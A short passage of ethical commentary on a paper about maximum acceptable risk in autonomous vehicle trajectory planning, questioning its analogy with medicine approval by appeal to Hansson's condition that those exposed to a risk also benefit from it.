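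Geisslinger and colleagues don't set a maximum acceptable risk, because they think society should choose it. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to require machines to be considerably safer. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

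The comparison with medicines is helpful only up to a point, because a patient who risks a drug's side effects is usually the person it might cure, and she can refuse to take it. A pedestrian can't refuse to share the street with a driverless car and may get nothing from its journey. Meeting Hansson's condition would require showing that the people exposed to the risk also benefit from the system, and a favourable total isn't enough to establish that.
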